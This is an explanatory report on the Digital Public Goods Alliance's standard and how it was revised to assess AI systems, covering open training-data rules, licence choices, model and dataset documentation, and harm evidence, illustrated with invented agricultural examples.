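# The Digital Public Goods Alliance and AI Systems as Digital Public Goods

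## The alliance, its standard, and why AI systems are hard to assess

The Digital Public Goods Alliance (DPGA) is an international membership body that maintains a standard for digital public goods (DPGs) and a public list of the products that meet it. A DPG can be software, a dataset, a collection of content or an AI system. It must have an open licence, meet legal and safety requirements, and help to advance the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs), the 17 goals that UN member states set for 2030. The list, called the DPG Registry, had 259 entries in November 2026, according to the DPGA's *Unlocking the potential of open-source to drive real-world impact*. The entries include DHIS2, the health software on which Sri Lanka built a COVID-19 tracker, and MOSIP, which governments use to build national identity systems, but very few are AI systems.

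The term "public good" comes from economics. A good is public when nobody can practically stop others from using it and one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else. Street lighting is a textbook example. Open-source software comes close, since anyone may copy it and copying takes nothing away from the original.

### Origins, members and money

In July 2018 the UN Secretary-General convened a High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, co-chaired by Melinda Gates and Jack Ma. Its June 2019 report recommended that a broad alliance, including the UN, create a platform for sharing digital public goods and pooling datasets. The United Nations' *Road map for digital cooperation* (2020) sets out the reasoning. Copyright and proprietary systems limited access to many digital tools, and the open ones often did not suit the languages or infrastructure of the places that needed them. There was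 no obvious place to look for suitable tools, and even a government that found one still needed support and money to use it.

Four organisations founded the DPGA in 2019 to fill that gap. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Welcomes Governance Board* (2022) lists them as UNICEF, the Norwegian aid agency Norad, Sierra Leone's Directorate of Science, Technology and Innovation, and iSPIRT, an Indian non-governmental technology group. Norad, UNICEF and Sierra Leone still sit on the governing board, now alongside the German development ministry, the UN Development Programme and India's EkStep Foundation. The DPGA's staff, the Secretariat, run it day to day under a chief executive who answers to the board.

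Norad is also the main funder, providing 96 million Norwegian kroner in core funding from 2024 to 2028, according to the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *DPGA Governance Board*. The only other funder listed there is the Gates Foundation, with $2.7 million for a campaign to help 50 countries build digital public infrastructure. Funders sign a code of conduct meant to protect the Secretariat's neutrality, which matters more here than in most membership bodies because members also submit their own products for assessment.

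Membership reached 60 in November 2026, up from 50 a year earlier, when Kenya, Kazakhstan, the French Inria Foundation and an organisation called CDPI joined at a meeting in Paris. Members are governments, multilateral bodies, and non-profit and for-profit organisations, and each commits to activities on a public roadmap. Kenya, for instance, promised to train more than 200 civil servants in open-source development, security and governance, and to nominate at least two home-grown products for assessment.

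Recognition mainly brings a product's owner visibility. The Digital Public Goods Alliance tells prospective applicants that they will gain a mark showing that their product meets a minimum standard, a place in a registry that governments and aid agencies consult, possible deployments, and contact with other product owners. Recognition does not include a grant, so its value depends on whether buyers and funders trust the label. This is a large part of why the rules for AI have been contentious.

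### The nine indicators

The DPG Standard turns the definition of a digital public good into nine requirements, called indicators. It began as a list of 51, which the DPGA used in a preliminary review of early-grade reading projects and then cut down. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Submission Guide* gives the current nine, with the evidence that applicants must supply:

1. SDG relevance: the applicant explains which Goals the product helps to advance, and how.
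2. Open licensing: the product carries a licence from the DPGA's approved list for that type of product.
3. Clear ownership: public documents identify the owner.
4. Platform independence: if the product depends on a closed component, users can replace that component with an open one without a major overhaul.
5. Documentation: the applicant publishes technical material, such as specifications for software or a description of every field in a dataset.
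6. Data extraction: users can move non-personal data in or out in a non-proprietary format such as CSV or JSON.
7. Privacy and applicable laws: the design complies with the relevant law, such as the EU's data protection regulation.
8. Standards and best practices: the applicant lists the open standards and principles that the product follows.
9. Do no harm by design: the applicant describes its safeguards for personal data, its handling of illegal or inappropriate content, and its protection of users from harassment.

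Only the second indicator concerns the licence, so a fully open-source product can still fail the standard if it lacks a privacy policy or a plausible link to the SDGs.

### How assessment works

An authorised representative of the owner fills in an online application, and the answers go into the public domain. The Secretariat's technical reviewers then check the application against each indicator, aiming to finish within 30 days. Most of the evidence is links and written descriptions, so the review seems closer to a document check than a test of the product in use.

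A product that meets every requirement goes on the Registry, and there is no partial or graded status. Recognition lasts one year. At renewal, reviewers look at what has changed and check existing entries against any new rules. If the product no longer complies or the owner does not reply, they mark the entry "Expired" and remove it. The DPGA certified 46 new products in 2025, a quarter more than in 2024, according to its *About Digital Public Goods*.

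The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard* states that reviewers judge the design of the core product and do not evaluate local implementations, a limit that matters a good deal for AI. If a ministry installs a recognised identity system and runs it badly, that does not affect the system's status.

### Who changes the rules

The Standard Council decides on changes to the Standard. It is an internal body whose core consists of the Secretariat's chief operating officer, chief technology officer and standards lead. The December 2024 version of the Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Digital Public Goods Standard Governance* describes two ways for a proposal to reach the Council. Anyone can post one on GitHub, the code-hosting site where the DPGA keeps the text of the Standard. The Secretariat can also set up an expert group, whose members serve in a personal capacity and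 submit recommendations.

If the Council takes up a proposal, it publishes it for comment. The comment period is one week for small corrections, three weeks for significant changes to the indicators, and four weeks for changes to the purpose or scope of the Standard, which the chief executive must approve before the period opens. The Council then reviews the comments and settles the final text by consensus, or by a supermajority vote if it cannot agree. Anyone who objects to a decision can appeal, also on GitHub. The Council must then justify its decision in detail, and the chief executive considers the appeal.

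The DPGA used this procedure to revise its privacy rules. According to *DPGA Launches Strengthened Privacy and Data Security Framework for Digital Public Goods* (Taneja, 2025), the Secretariat and the Open Knowledge Foundation assembled a group of privacy specialists in April 2024. The group looked for gaps in indicators 7 and 9 and sent its recommendations to the Council, which "reviewed and adapted" them. In September 2025, the DPGA announced six new mandatory requirements. Among other things, applicants must say whether they collect only the personal data the product needs and how the product can delete that data.

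So expert groups advise, and the staff who assess applications also decide the rules. The DPGA argues that a council of staff is more neutral than one drawn from interested parties, which seems reasonable for a body whose members include product owners. But this arrangement lets the Council depart from its experts' advice, and the only appeal is to the Council's own chief executive. Both points matter for the AI rules, on which another expert group, convened with UNICEF in 2023, advised.

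### What an AI system is made of

The DPGA uses "AI system" to mean a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions, or generates outputs such as text and images. *AI systems as digital public goods* (Mirón Torres, 2025), by the DPGA's chief technology officer, divides an AI system into data, code and a model. The model consists of an architecture and parameters, mainly the weights.

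A very small system shows what each part does. Suppose an agricultural agency wants to forecast maize yields from rainfall. Its data are records from 500 farms, each giving the season's rainfall in millimetres and the harvest in kilograms per hectare. The agency uses most of the records for training, some to choose between versions of the model (validation), and the rest to measure the final version's accuracy on farms not used to develop it (testing). The architecture is the form of the calculation, here a straight line: yield = a × rainfall + b. The code is the program that cleans the records, finds the values of a and b that best fit the training data, and later produces forecasts. The weights are those values, say a = 2 and b = 400. For a season with 600 mm of rain, the system forecasts 1,600 kg per hectare.

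Suppose the agency publishes only the code. Anyone who downloads it gets a program that will fit a line to any table of numbers. The program does not contain the 2 or the 400, so it cannot forecast anything, and nobody can recover those values without the farm records. In ordinary software, by contrast, the source code fully determines what the program does.

Publishing the weights as well makes the system usable. Other people can run it and adjust a and b with their own records. But they need the data to check whether all 500 farms had irrigation, in which case the forecasts would mislead farmers who depend on rain. They also need it to check whether some test farms were among the training farms, which would inflate the reported accuracy, and to refit the line without a district that had a faulty rain gauge. A large language model has billions of weights instead of two, and hardly any of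 them means anything on its own, so inspecting them is an even poorer substitute for seeing the training data.

Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026) describe the same difficulty as a problem of assessment in *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report for the Asian Development Bank. They write that an AI system's behaviour cannot be inferred from its source code, and that the origin and licensing of its training data are often unclear or legally constrained. They also write that the harms arise largely when someone deploys the system, rather than when the developer releases it. This is awkward for a standard that does not consider local implementations.

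### A definition that ran ahead of the indicators

In its 2020 road map, the United Nations included "open artificial intelligence models" among the kinds of digital public good, alongside software, data, standards and content. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *setting a standard for digital public goods* shows that Version 1.0 of the Standard also allowed applications for AI models. But Stinckwich and colleagues point out that the indicators and review procedures developed mainly around software and data that did not involve AI.

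Two indicators illustrate the mismatch. Platform independence assumes that a developer can remove and replace a closed component, such as a commercial mapping service inside an app. Training data can't be replaced this way because it has already shaped the model's weights, and using a different dataset means training again and getting a different model. For "do no harm", the three headings in the submission guide cover personal data, content and interaction between users. The maize system might hold no personal data, host no content and connect no users, so none of the three would apply to it, however badly it served farmers without irrigation. The DPGA added questions on bias and risk for AI systems in its 2025 revision.

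None of the nine indicators covers the cost of running a product. This omission is minor for most software, but it may not be for a large AI model. In a foreword to the United Nations University report, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, notes that an openly licensed system can still be inaccessible to people who lack the computing power and expertise to operate it.

### Two outside yardsticks

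The DPGA prefers to build on definitions that already have wide support. For software licences, it relies on the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software. No comparable definition existed for AI until 2024, when two candidates appeared.

The first was the OSI's own Open Source AI Definition (OSAID), published in October 2024. It requires that anyone be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. The developer must release the weights and the complete code used to train and run the system. The training data can stay private, but the developer must describe it in enough detail for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The description must include where the data came from, how the developer selected and processed it, and where others can obtain whatever is public or on sale. The agency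 in the example could still qualify if it kept its farm records confidential but described them thoroughly.

The other candidate was the Linux Foundation's Model Openness Framework (MOF), which lists the components of a complete model release and sorts releases into three classes. Each class includes everything in the one below it.

| Class | What the developer releases | What others can do |
|---|---|---|
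| III, Open Model | Architecture, final weights and basic documentation, including evaluation results | Run the model and build on it |
| II, Open Tooling | Also the code for training, running and evaluating the model, and the evaluation data | Check the reported results and see how training worked |
| I, Open Science | Also the training data, the code that prepared it, a full research paper and intermediate versions of the weights | Retrace the development from start to finish |

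The OSAID is pass or fail, which suits a registry that either lists a product or doesn't. The MOF assigns a class, so the DPGA had to choose a passing class before it could use the framework for recognition. It chose the highest class, Open Science, "including open training data", as the threshold for AI systems (Digital Public Goods Alliance, 2026).

The DPGA's rules are compatible with both yardsticks, as Mirón Torres says, but only in one direction. Publishing all of a system's training data goes further than the OSAID requires. But if the agency released its code, its weights and a careful description of the 500 farms without the records themselves, it could call the system open source by the OSI's definition, and the system would still fail the DPG Standard.

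## What the expert group proposed between 2023 and 2024

Applicants had run into problems with training data before the group existed. In November 2022, the GitHub user iperdomo asked the DPGA in *Sources of Open AI models must also be open?* (2022) whether an open AI model also needed open training data, and gave two cases where that would be hard. One was a speech-recognition model trained on children's voices, because nobody could release the recordings without elaborate parental consent. The other was a model that used Google search trends, for which there was no open substitute.

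The longest reply came in April 2023 from Jaan Li, a visiting professor at the University of Tartu in Estonia and later a named member of the group. Li taught people to use ClinicalBERT, an openly licensed language model for medical records. Estonia had 414 residents of African descent in 2011, and Li worried that its doctors would miss conditions such as sickle cell anaemia. A US research programme holds health records from up to 78,040 Black participants. Sharing such records abroad could break several laws, but a model trained on them can be shared. Li argued that a rule requiring open datasets would keep models like this from patients who need them. That seems somewhat overstated, since a model that fails the DPG Standard loses only the label and is still free to download.

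### Members and mandate

The Secretariat and UNICEF convened the community of practice in spring 2023. DPGA staff wrote in the same GitHub thread that the group would run for a couple of months, but it did not submit its recommendations until August 2024.

More than 50 people took part. Lea Gimpel's *Community of Practice Recommendations for Assessing AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* names 43 of them. Nine came from UN bodies and five from the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society in Germany. Others came from Creative Commons and from universities and research groups in Ghana, India, Sri Lanka and Brazil. Google was the only large AI developer on the list.

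Two members, Deb Bryant and Stefano Maffulli, came from the Open Source Initiative, which was drafting the OSAID at the same time. The OSI had joined the DPGA at the start of 2023, and its *OSI work in developing an Open Source AI definition* lists the group among its contributions to the alliance. So when the group later advised the DPGA to rely on the OSAID, some of that advice came from the organization behind the definition. The connection was public, and the DPGA's chief executive, Liv Marte Nordhaug (2024), writes in *The Role of Open Data in AI systems as Digital Public Goods* that the group always meant to build on the OSI's work.

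The group's task was to give the Standard Council non-binding advice on how the Standard should assess AI. It had to work out how far the principles of responsible AI belonged in the Standard, how open the training and test data had to be, and which licences to accept. It left aside legislation and the question of who would check developers' claims that their systems were fair or safe, although it thought public verification would be better than self-declaration.

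### The discussion paper, August 2023

*Core Considerations for Exploring AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, the first paper from the Digital Public Goods Alliance's expert group, proposed assessing "AI systems" instead of "AI models". The wider term includes the data, the outputs and how people interact with the machine. This might matter for the maize forecaster from the previous section, because the effect of a forecast of 1,600 kg per hectare depends on whether an adviser presents it to a farmer as a rough guide or a bank uses it to set the farmer's credit limit.

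After widening the subject, the group limited its inquiry to components the Standard could define, mainly licences and documentation. Stinckwich and colleagues point out that the 2024 recommendations still dealt mostly with what a model's developer must provide. The recommendations contain little for organisations that deploy a system or build a service on one.

The group listed seven features of responsible AI:

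- transparency about data, decisions and known limits
- fairness, including participatory design, continuous user feedback and tests for bias
- privacy and security
- accountability, with clear responsibility for outcomes
- human oversight
- sustainability, meaning a small environmental footprint
- risk mitigation, which here meant that users can challenge a decision and seek redress

It then ruled human oversight and sustainability out of scope, because the Standard covers a product's design, not its implementation. This makes sense for oversight, since a developer cannot control whether a ministry's staff check the forecasts. The reasoning is weaker for sustainability, because the developer has already used the energy for training by the time anyone applies for recognition. The 2024 recommendations included both features.

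The group also distinguished implementation-based harms from use-based harms. Bias in the training data, such as maize records that all come from irrigated farms, is an implementation-based harm that testing and documentation can catch. A use-based harm occurs when someone uses a sound system for a bad purpose, such as a trader using the forecasts to buy cheaply from farmers who haven't seen them. Open licensing makes use-based harms difficult to prevent because it lets anyone use the product for any purpose. The group noted that most open-source developers have no overview of who uses their work and do not consider themselves liable.

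One possible answer was the responsible AI licence, or RAIL. It lets others use and adapt a model but forbids listed uses, and anyone who passes on a modified version must pass on the restrictions too. Contractor, McDuff and colleagues (2020), in *Behavioral Use Licensing for Responsible AI*, had promoted such licences as a way to set legally enforceable conditions on use. In August 2023 the group was interested but doubtful, asking who would have a reason to adopt these licences and how anyone would exercise control under them.

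### The interim data rule

In May 2023, while the group deliberated, DPGA staff set out three interim conditions for incoming applications on GitHub. The model's code had to carry an OSI-approved licence. The training datasets had to be publicly available under an open data licence. Developers had to train the model using only those datasets and provide enough documentation for others to reproduce the work. The discussion paper extends the licensing requirement to test data, citing reproducibility and platform independence. The DPGA's *Open AI Guide* for applicants added that, until the group reported, the DPGA would reject models involving personal data unless the privacy concerns were easy to resolve.

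This was a strict rule, and the group acknowledged that many AI products would probably fail it. The group also questioned whether openness always serves the people the data describe, citing open datasets of indigenous languages. If a community's recordings are free to all, the organisations best placed to profit are those with the most money and computing power, which are seldom in the community. The group concluded that datasets that contain sensitive information or could otherwise be misused needed limited and managed access, which the interim rule did not allow.

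### The gradient proposal, October 2023

Two months later the hosts, in consultation with the group, proposed relaxing the rule. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Exploring a Gradient Approach to the Openness of AI System Components* (2023) set a separate minimum level of openness for each component. The idea came partly from the AI researcher Irene Solaiman, who had described generative AI releases as ranging from closed to open, and partly from Tim Berners-Lee's five-star scale for open data.

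| Component | What would be enough for recognition | Documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Fully open training and test data; or samples, synthetic data or hosted access to the full datasets; or data under a use-restricting licence | A data card covering provenance, structure and processing |
| Model | Weights and architecture, under an open-source licence or a use-restricting one such as RAIL | A model card or system card |
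| Code | Training and inference code, under an open-source licence that meets OSI standards | Ordinary software documentation |

Synthetic data are artificial records that imitate the patterns in real ones. Hosted access lets outsiders work with the data on a system the owner controls. The hosts called these alternatives "aspirational openness". They used "ethical openness" for models whose licences restrict how they can be used, though they were already considering renaming that category.

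They gave several reasons for being most permissive about data. They argued that training data are not equivalent to source code, because nobody can recreate a model from the data alone. Recreating a model exactly is also of limited use, given the cost. Testing a model's safety requires its weights and architecture, which the proposal made compulsory. Auditors still need to understand the data, but the hosts thought this was possible without the complete dataset. A flexible rule would also accommodate data rights and cultures with different views on sharing.

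These arguments hold better for some purposes than for others. A random sample of 50 maize farms would probably show that every farm had irrigation, but it would be a poor way to check whether farms from the test data had slipped into the training data, since most of the duplicates would lie outside the sample. Synthetic records would be worse for this because they don't describe real farms. Hosted access to all the data would allow the check, yet the proposal grouped the three alternatives at the same level. The argument about cost also applies mainly to very large models. Anyone with a laptop could refit the maize line in seconds, and many of the systems that public agencies build are probably closer to that size.

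The hosts themselves also saw that a developer who could publish everything has less reason to do so if a sample is enough to gain recognition. They listed this problem among the questions for the group to settle, along with which use restrictions to allow and whether the framework would work on real applications.

### Back to pass or fail

By August 2024 the group had dropped the gradient as a test. It recommended that the DPGA classify each model release as conforming to the OSAID or not.

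Gimpel gives two main reasons. First, the Standard is pass or fail, and the Secretariat needed a distinction it could apply. Second, complete disclosure, as in the MOF's top class, is a goal of open science, whereas the DPG Standard exists to get usable products into use. Some members still wanted applicants to document each component's openness under the MOF, alongside the pass-or-fail decision.

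The first reason is not a complete argument against the gradient proposal, which also gave a yes-or-no answer. A system passed if its data, model and code each met the minimum. But under that proposal, the Secretariat would have had to maintain its own list of acceptable substitutes and licences and defend every choice. Using the OSAID moved much of that work to the OSI. It also meant depending on a draft, because the OSI did not publish version 1.0 until two months after the group submitted its advice.

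The group wanted developers to provide more than the detailed description of data that the OSAID accepts. It recommended that they release as much data as possible, and suggested open subsets, a sample, synthetic data or instructions for accessing gated datasets. Most of these options had appeared in the gradient proposal as possible substitutes for open data, but the group now proposed them in addition to the OSAID's requirements. It also suggested that the DPGA encourage developers to submit their open datasets for recognition separately.

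Members disagreed most about data. Many held that a system without open training data isn't truly open, and that the DPGA would miss a chance to push for more sharing if it did not require such data. Gimpel does not give numbers for either side. The phrase "as much as possible" seems to be a compromise between them, but it would have been hard to apply because the recommendations do not specify who decides what is possible or on what evidence. Stinckwich and colleagues make the related criticism that the group's earlier concerns about exploitation and collective rights never became criteria a reviewer could check. In the end, the Council kept the open-data requirement.

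### Why the group rejected responsible AI licences

The argument for accepting RAIL licences was that the DPG Standard, unlike the OSAID, requires products to do no harm by design, and these licences were the only tool under discussion aimed directly at harmful use. While the group was still meeting, *On the Standardization of Behavioral Use Clauses and Their Adoption* (2024) found that they were the second most common type of licence in its sample. *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence* (McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues, 2025) found licences with clauses restricting use on 12.1% of the licensed models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models, compared with 61.5% for conventional open-source licences. Refusing RAIL therefore excluded a sizeable minority of models, whatever their other merits.

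Some members objected on principle to licences that forbid certain uses, arguing that a public good should be free for any use. Others feared that such licences would give developers a false sense of security, leading them to list forbidden uses and skip the harder work of testing. The group concluded that licences are unsuitable for preventing harm because they are so difficult to enforce, and it advised the DPGA not to accept those that restrict use.

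Later evidence mostly supports the group on enforcement. In *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025) audited the licences of 1.6 million models and 140,000 software projects. In 35.5% of cases where a model went into an application, the application's developers dropped restrictive terms and relicensed it permissively. That figure covers restrictive clauses in general and does not measure how often anyone used a model for a forbidden purpose, but it suggests that restrictions often fail to reach the people they are supposed to bind. McDuff and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the 2020 proposal, favour these licences but concede that tools for tracking adherence are "severely lacking" and that no court has tested the clauses.

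Gimpel does not discuss one counterargument. A clause that nobody routinely polices can still give an owner grounds to act against a large and visible offender, and a company with lawyers may avoid the forbidden use for that reason. Without a court case, it is unclear how effective such a clause would be. But this argument probably could not have changed the outcome, because the group had chosen the OSAID as its test. The OSAID requires freedom to use a system for any purpose, so a model under a RAIL licence would have failed.

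The same restrictions cause problems when applied to datasets, which the gradient proposal would have allowed. The Allen Institute for AI first released Dolma, a large collection of training text, under a licence that restricted its use. It later switched to an open licence, and McDuff and colleagues write that this made it possible to release the OLMo language models, which were trained on Dolma, under an ordinary open-source licence.

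The expert group rejected RAIL, which left no specific remedy for harm caused by how a system is used. Stinckwich and colleagues note that the group proposed no other way to monitor what happens after release or to assign responsibility once someone has adapted the system.

### Risk documents and the carbon estimate

The group focused on what developers can do before release. It took its principles from UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on the ethics of AI and proposed additions to the ninth indicator, "do no harm by design". Developers would have to show that they had tested the model for bias, fairness, security, resilience, transparency and accountability, and had acted on any potential harm they found. They would also have to show that they had taken steps to explain the model's outputs and ensure human oversight.

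Three documents would be mandatory: a risk assessment for the developer's intended uses, a responsible use guide, and a plan for applying safety-by-design principles. For the maize system, the assessment might consider what a farmer loses by planting on a bad forecast, and the guide might warn against using the system in districts unlike those in the data. Such a guide covers some of the same issues as a RAIL licence, but its advice has no legal force.

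Members worried about how much of this a small team could manage, and debated which measures to require and which only to recommend. They made the three documents compulsory and asked the Secretariat to supply templates, which would save applicants work and make submissions easier to compare. Stinckwich and colleagues consider this insufficient because the group proposed no lighter requirements for small teams, and the rules could therefore favour organisations that already have compliance staff.

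The group also wanted to require an estimate of the carbon emitted in training, which developers could produce with a free tool such as CodeCarbon. It hoped to encourage efficient models, but it recognised that the figure could mislead. Emissions are roughly the electricity used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the grid, so two equally efficient teams can report very different totals. If each team uses 10,000 kilowatt-hours to train the same model, the total is 500 kg of carbon dioxide on a grid that emits 0.05 kg per kilowatt-hour, but 7,000 kg on a coal-heavy grid that emits 0.7 kg.

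For this reason the group suggested that the DPGA also consider the energy used to train and run a model. Comparing kilowatt-hours would remove the effect of the grid, but it would not help teams with old hardware, which uses more electricity for the same work. The group acknowledged that these teams are often smaller and poorer.

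## What an AI system must release and document

The Standard Council accepted some of the expert group's advice but not its advice on data. On 5 November 2024 the Council published its own proposal on GitHub and opened four weeks of public comment. The proposal kept the interim rule on open training data. Nordhaug wrote that the rule might be relaxed once the DPGA better understood the tools for sharing data responsibly. The DPGA opened submissions under the revised rules on 21 May 2025.

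The AI rules appear not to have changed since, although the DPGA added privacy questions for all applicants in September 2025. In February 2026, the DPGA's GitHub still listed 2 July 2025 as the date of the last update to the Standard's files. In June, *Navigating Alignment in AI Systems as DPGs* (Gimpel and Mirón Torres, 2026) confirmed that the Standard still required open training data, while the Secretariat reviewed how that clause should apply to AI. The DPGA's account of the members' meeting that November, *From individual projects to stronger communities* (2026), describes workshops on AI but announces no new rule.

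### Five components and their licences

Mirón Torres splits the data, code and model into five components. An applicant must release all of them.

| Component | What it includes | Accepted licences |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | All data for training, validating and testing the system | Licences that conform to the Open Definition, such as CC BY 4.0 |
| Training code | Programs that prepare the data and train, validate and test the model | OSI-approved licences, such as Apache 2.0 |
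| Other code | Programs that run the finished model, with supporting libraries and tools | OSI-approved licences |
| Architecture | The type of model, its layers and its structure | OSI-approved licences |
| Parameters | The weights, and training settings such as the optimiser | Terms that conform to the OSI's Open Source Definition |

The wording for parameters is slightly looser than for code. An OSI-approved licence is one the OSI has reviewed and listed, whereas other terms can conform to the definition without that approval. The wording probably differs because software licences don't suit weights well. Caldeira (2025), a Red Hat executive writing for the Linux Foundation, argues that weights are data, so a software licence can be legally ambiguous when applied to them. Responsible AI licences qualify under neither wording, because they restrict use, which the Open Source Definition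 does not allow.

The Open Definition, which the Open Knowledge Foundation maintains, sets similar conditions for data and content licences. A conforming licence lets anyone use, change and share the material for any purpose. It may require users to credit the source or to release adapted versions under the same terms, but it can impose few other conditions. The Digital Public Goods Alliance publishes its resources for applicants under such a licence, CC BY-SA 4.0, which allows adaptation "for any purpose, even commercially".

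A non-commercial licence does not qualify because it limits the purposes for which data can be used. Under such a licence, a university could study a set of maize records, but a company hired by a ministry to run its forecasting service might not be able to use them. A licence that forbids adapted versions does not qualify either, nor does data published on a public website without a licence. The Digital Public Goods Alliance's *Licensing within the Digital Public Goods Standard* explains that an open product needs terms that allow distribution and reuse.

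The DPGA accepted non-commercial licences for content collections, but not for datasets, in version 1.1.4 of its Standard, released in January 2021. It had removed this exception by the time of the Council's AI proposal.

### The model card and the datasheet

The documentation has to be good enough for a technically skilled person who has never seen the system to understand, use and adapt it. Applicants can choose their own format and can put everything in one document. The model documentation must contain at least:

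- an overview, with the model's name, version, date, developer and contact details
- the intended uses and users, and the uses that are out of scope
- key performance figures, such as accuracy, precision (the share of the system's alarms that are correct) and recall (the share of real cases that it catches)
- known weaknesses, ways the model fails and potential biases

The data documentation must contain at least:

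- an overview, with the dataset's name, version, date, maintainer and uses
- technical details, including where the data came from, what each field means and how good the data are
- the composition of the dataset, including the number of records, any labels, and any split between training, validation and test data
- the sources and methods of collection, and how the developer cleaned and labelled the records

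The code needs ordinary software documentation that covers installation, modification and deployment.

*5. Documentation*, a page in the Digital Public Goods Alliance's wiki for applicants, also lists items that developers should consider but can leave out. Some are fairly important, such as performance figures for separate subgroups, estimates of uncertainty, details of consent and data retention, and the name of any existing model the developer started from. The maize agency could therefore publish one accuracy figure for the whole country, even if its forecasts were much worse in dry districts. It would have to disclose this weakness if it knew about it, but the wiki does not require the agency to publish the breakdown that would reveal it.

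The wiki also makes a research paper optional, a small departure from the top class of the MOF, which includes one. The DPGA's threshold therefore seems closer to that class on data than on documentation.

### Evidence on harm

Developers must also explain how they considered risk while building the system. They have to say how they tested it for bias, fairness, transparency and security, and what they did about any potential harm they found. The evidence falls under five headings:

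1. Proportionality: the system's effects on people, especially vulnerable groups, and the developer's engagement with those affected.
2. Bias and fairness: the steps the developer takes to monitor and reduce bias, and any assessment of fairness.
3. Risks and harms: validation tests, possible misuse, ethical considerations and guardrails.
4. Mitigations: checks on accuracy and quality, robustness, security, and human oversight.
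5. Transparency: how the model reaches its outputs, what the developer tells users, and labels on AI-generated content.

These headings name topics but set no thresholds, such as a maximum error rate, and require no fairness test. The DPGA's description of each heading also ends in "etc.", so it is hard to say which omission would get an application rejected. Reviewers have to judge whether a developer's response to a risk was "appropriate" mainly from the developer's own account.

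The DPGA has also been inconsistent about whether this evidence is compulsory. Mirón Torres introduced the five headings as minimum requirements, and the wiki includes the risk assessment in its list of required documents. But in June 2026 Gimpel and Mirón Torres referred to "mandatory model cards, datasheets, and the recommended AI risk assessment". They may have meant that the choice of template is optional, since the DPGA encourages but does not require more comprehensive risk frameworks. Applicants would be wise to treat the five headings as mandatory, because that is how they are presented in the instructions for applicants.

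The privacy questions of September 2025 also apply to AI systems. Besides the questions on data minimisation and deletion, Taneja lists others that require applicants to explain how the product notifies users it is collecting personal data, supply a privacy policy, and identify which components process the data or give access to it.

These questions suit a running service better than a trained model. A clinic's software can delete a patient's record on request, but if a model was trained on that record, deleting it does not remove its influence on the model's weights. None of the questions mentions training data. An optional annex of best practices covers risks to groups, as well as techniques such as federated learning, in which a model trains on data that stay with their owners.

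### How the rules differ from the group's advice

| Measure | What the expert group advised in August 2024 | What the DPGA adopted |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Meet the OSAID, and release as much data as possible | Release all of it under an open licence |
| Licences that restrict use | Do not accept | Not accepted |
| Testing for bias, fairness, security and transparency | Mandatory evidence, with mitigation of any harm found | Mandatory evidence, under the five headings |
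| Risk assessment | Mandatory, for the intended uses | Mandatory in the applicants' wiki, "recommended" in the June 2026 article |
| Responsible use guide | Mandatory | No separate guide, but the model card must state intended and out-of-scope uses |
| Safety-by-design plan | Mandatory | No separate plan, but applicants must describe guardrails and mitigations |
| Templates | The Secretariat should supply them | Any template, with examples to consider |
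| Carbon estimate for training | Mandatory | Optional |

The Council was stricter than the group on data and more lenient on most of the other new measures. The lenient changes probably help small teams, which the group had worried about, because a team can reuse documents it already has. But they also make systems harder to compare. A ministry choosing between two systems will struggle if one developer reports bias by region and the other by sex.

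Dropping the mandatory carbon estimate seems reasonable, given the group's doubts about what the figure would mean. The case for dropping the responsible use guide is weaker. A note in a model card that dry districts are out of scope is useful to an engineer, but an agricultural adviser would probably need more explanation of when to distrust a forecast.

### An invented example: the crop-disease classifier

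Suppose the maize agency builds a phone app that identifies diseases from photographs of leaves. The agency and all the figures here are invented. The agency uses 20,000 photographs to develop the classifier. Its field staff took 18,000, which the agency publishes under CC BY 4.0. A seed company supplied the other 2,000 under a contract that lets the agency train on them but not redistribute them. The code, architecture and weights all carry acceptable licences.

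The application fails the open licensing indicator. Four of the five components pass, but a tenth of the dataset is closed, and the Standard gives no partial credit. Publishing only the other 18,000 photographs and keeping the same weights would not help, because the model was also trained on the company's 2,000 closed photographs. Retraining the model without those 2,000 and using them only for testing would not help either, because the rule also covers test data.

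The agency could ask the company for an open licence or take 2,000 new photographs. Otherwise it has to discard the old weights and train again on the 18,000 photographs. All five components would then pass, but the agency would have a different and possibly worse classifier.

How much worse depends on what the missing photographs showed. Suppose 1,800 of the original 20,000 showed a disease called grey leaf spot, and 1,500 of those came from the seed company. Only 300 examples remain among the 18,000. If the new classifier recognises half of the leaves with grey leaf spot and gets 95% of the others right, its overall accuracy on photographs with the same mix is

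(17,700 × 0.95 + 300 × 0.5) ÷ 18,000 ≈ 94%.

The overall figure looks good, but the app would miss grey leaf spot half the time. If the agency knows this, it must disclose it among the model's weaknesses. It is less clear whether the agency has to find out, because the rules require key performance figures but make subgroup results optional.

Retraining settles only the licence problem. The agency still owes:

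- a datasheet for the 18,000 photographs, covering who took them, who labelled the diseases and how the agency divided them for training and testing
- a model card for the new version, with new performance figures, since the old ones describe a classifier that the agency no longer offers
- installation, modification and deployment instructions for the code
- evidence under the five harm headings, which might cover the shortage of grey leaf spot examples and the cost to a farmer who sprays for the wrong disease
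- the ordinary evidence for the rest of the Standard, including answers to the privacy questions if the app collects personal data, such as a farmer's name or location

The Secretariat would probably have to take the agency's word that it had retrained. An outsider could repeat the training from the published code and photographs, but training usually involves some randomness, so slightly different weights would not prove that the agency had cheated.

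### Data behind a pre-trained base model

The example assumes that the agency trained its classifier from scratch. Many developers would instead fine-tune a base model, which means taking a model that someone else trained on millions of general photographs and training it further on their own leaf pictures. Many base models for images were trained on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs whose terms limit it to non-commercial research and education. If the agency fine-tuned one of these models, most of the data that shaped the final weights would not be open, even though its own 18,000 photographs would be.

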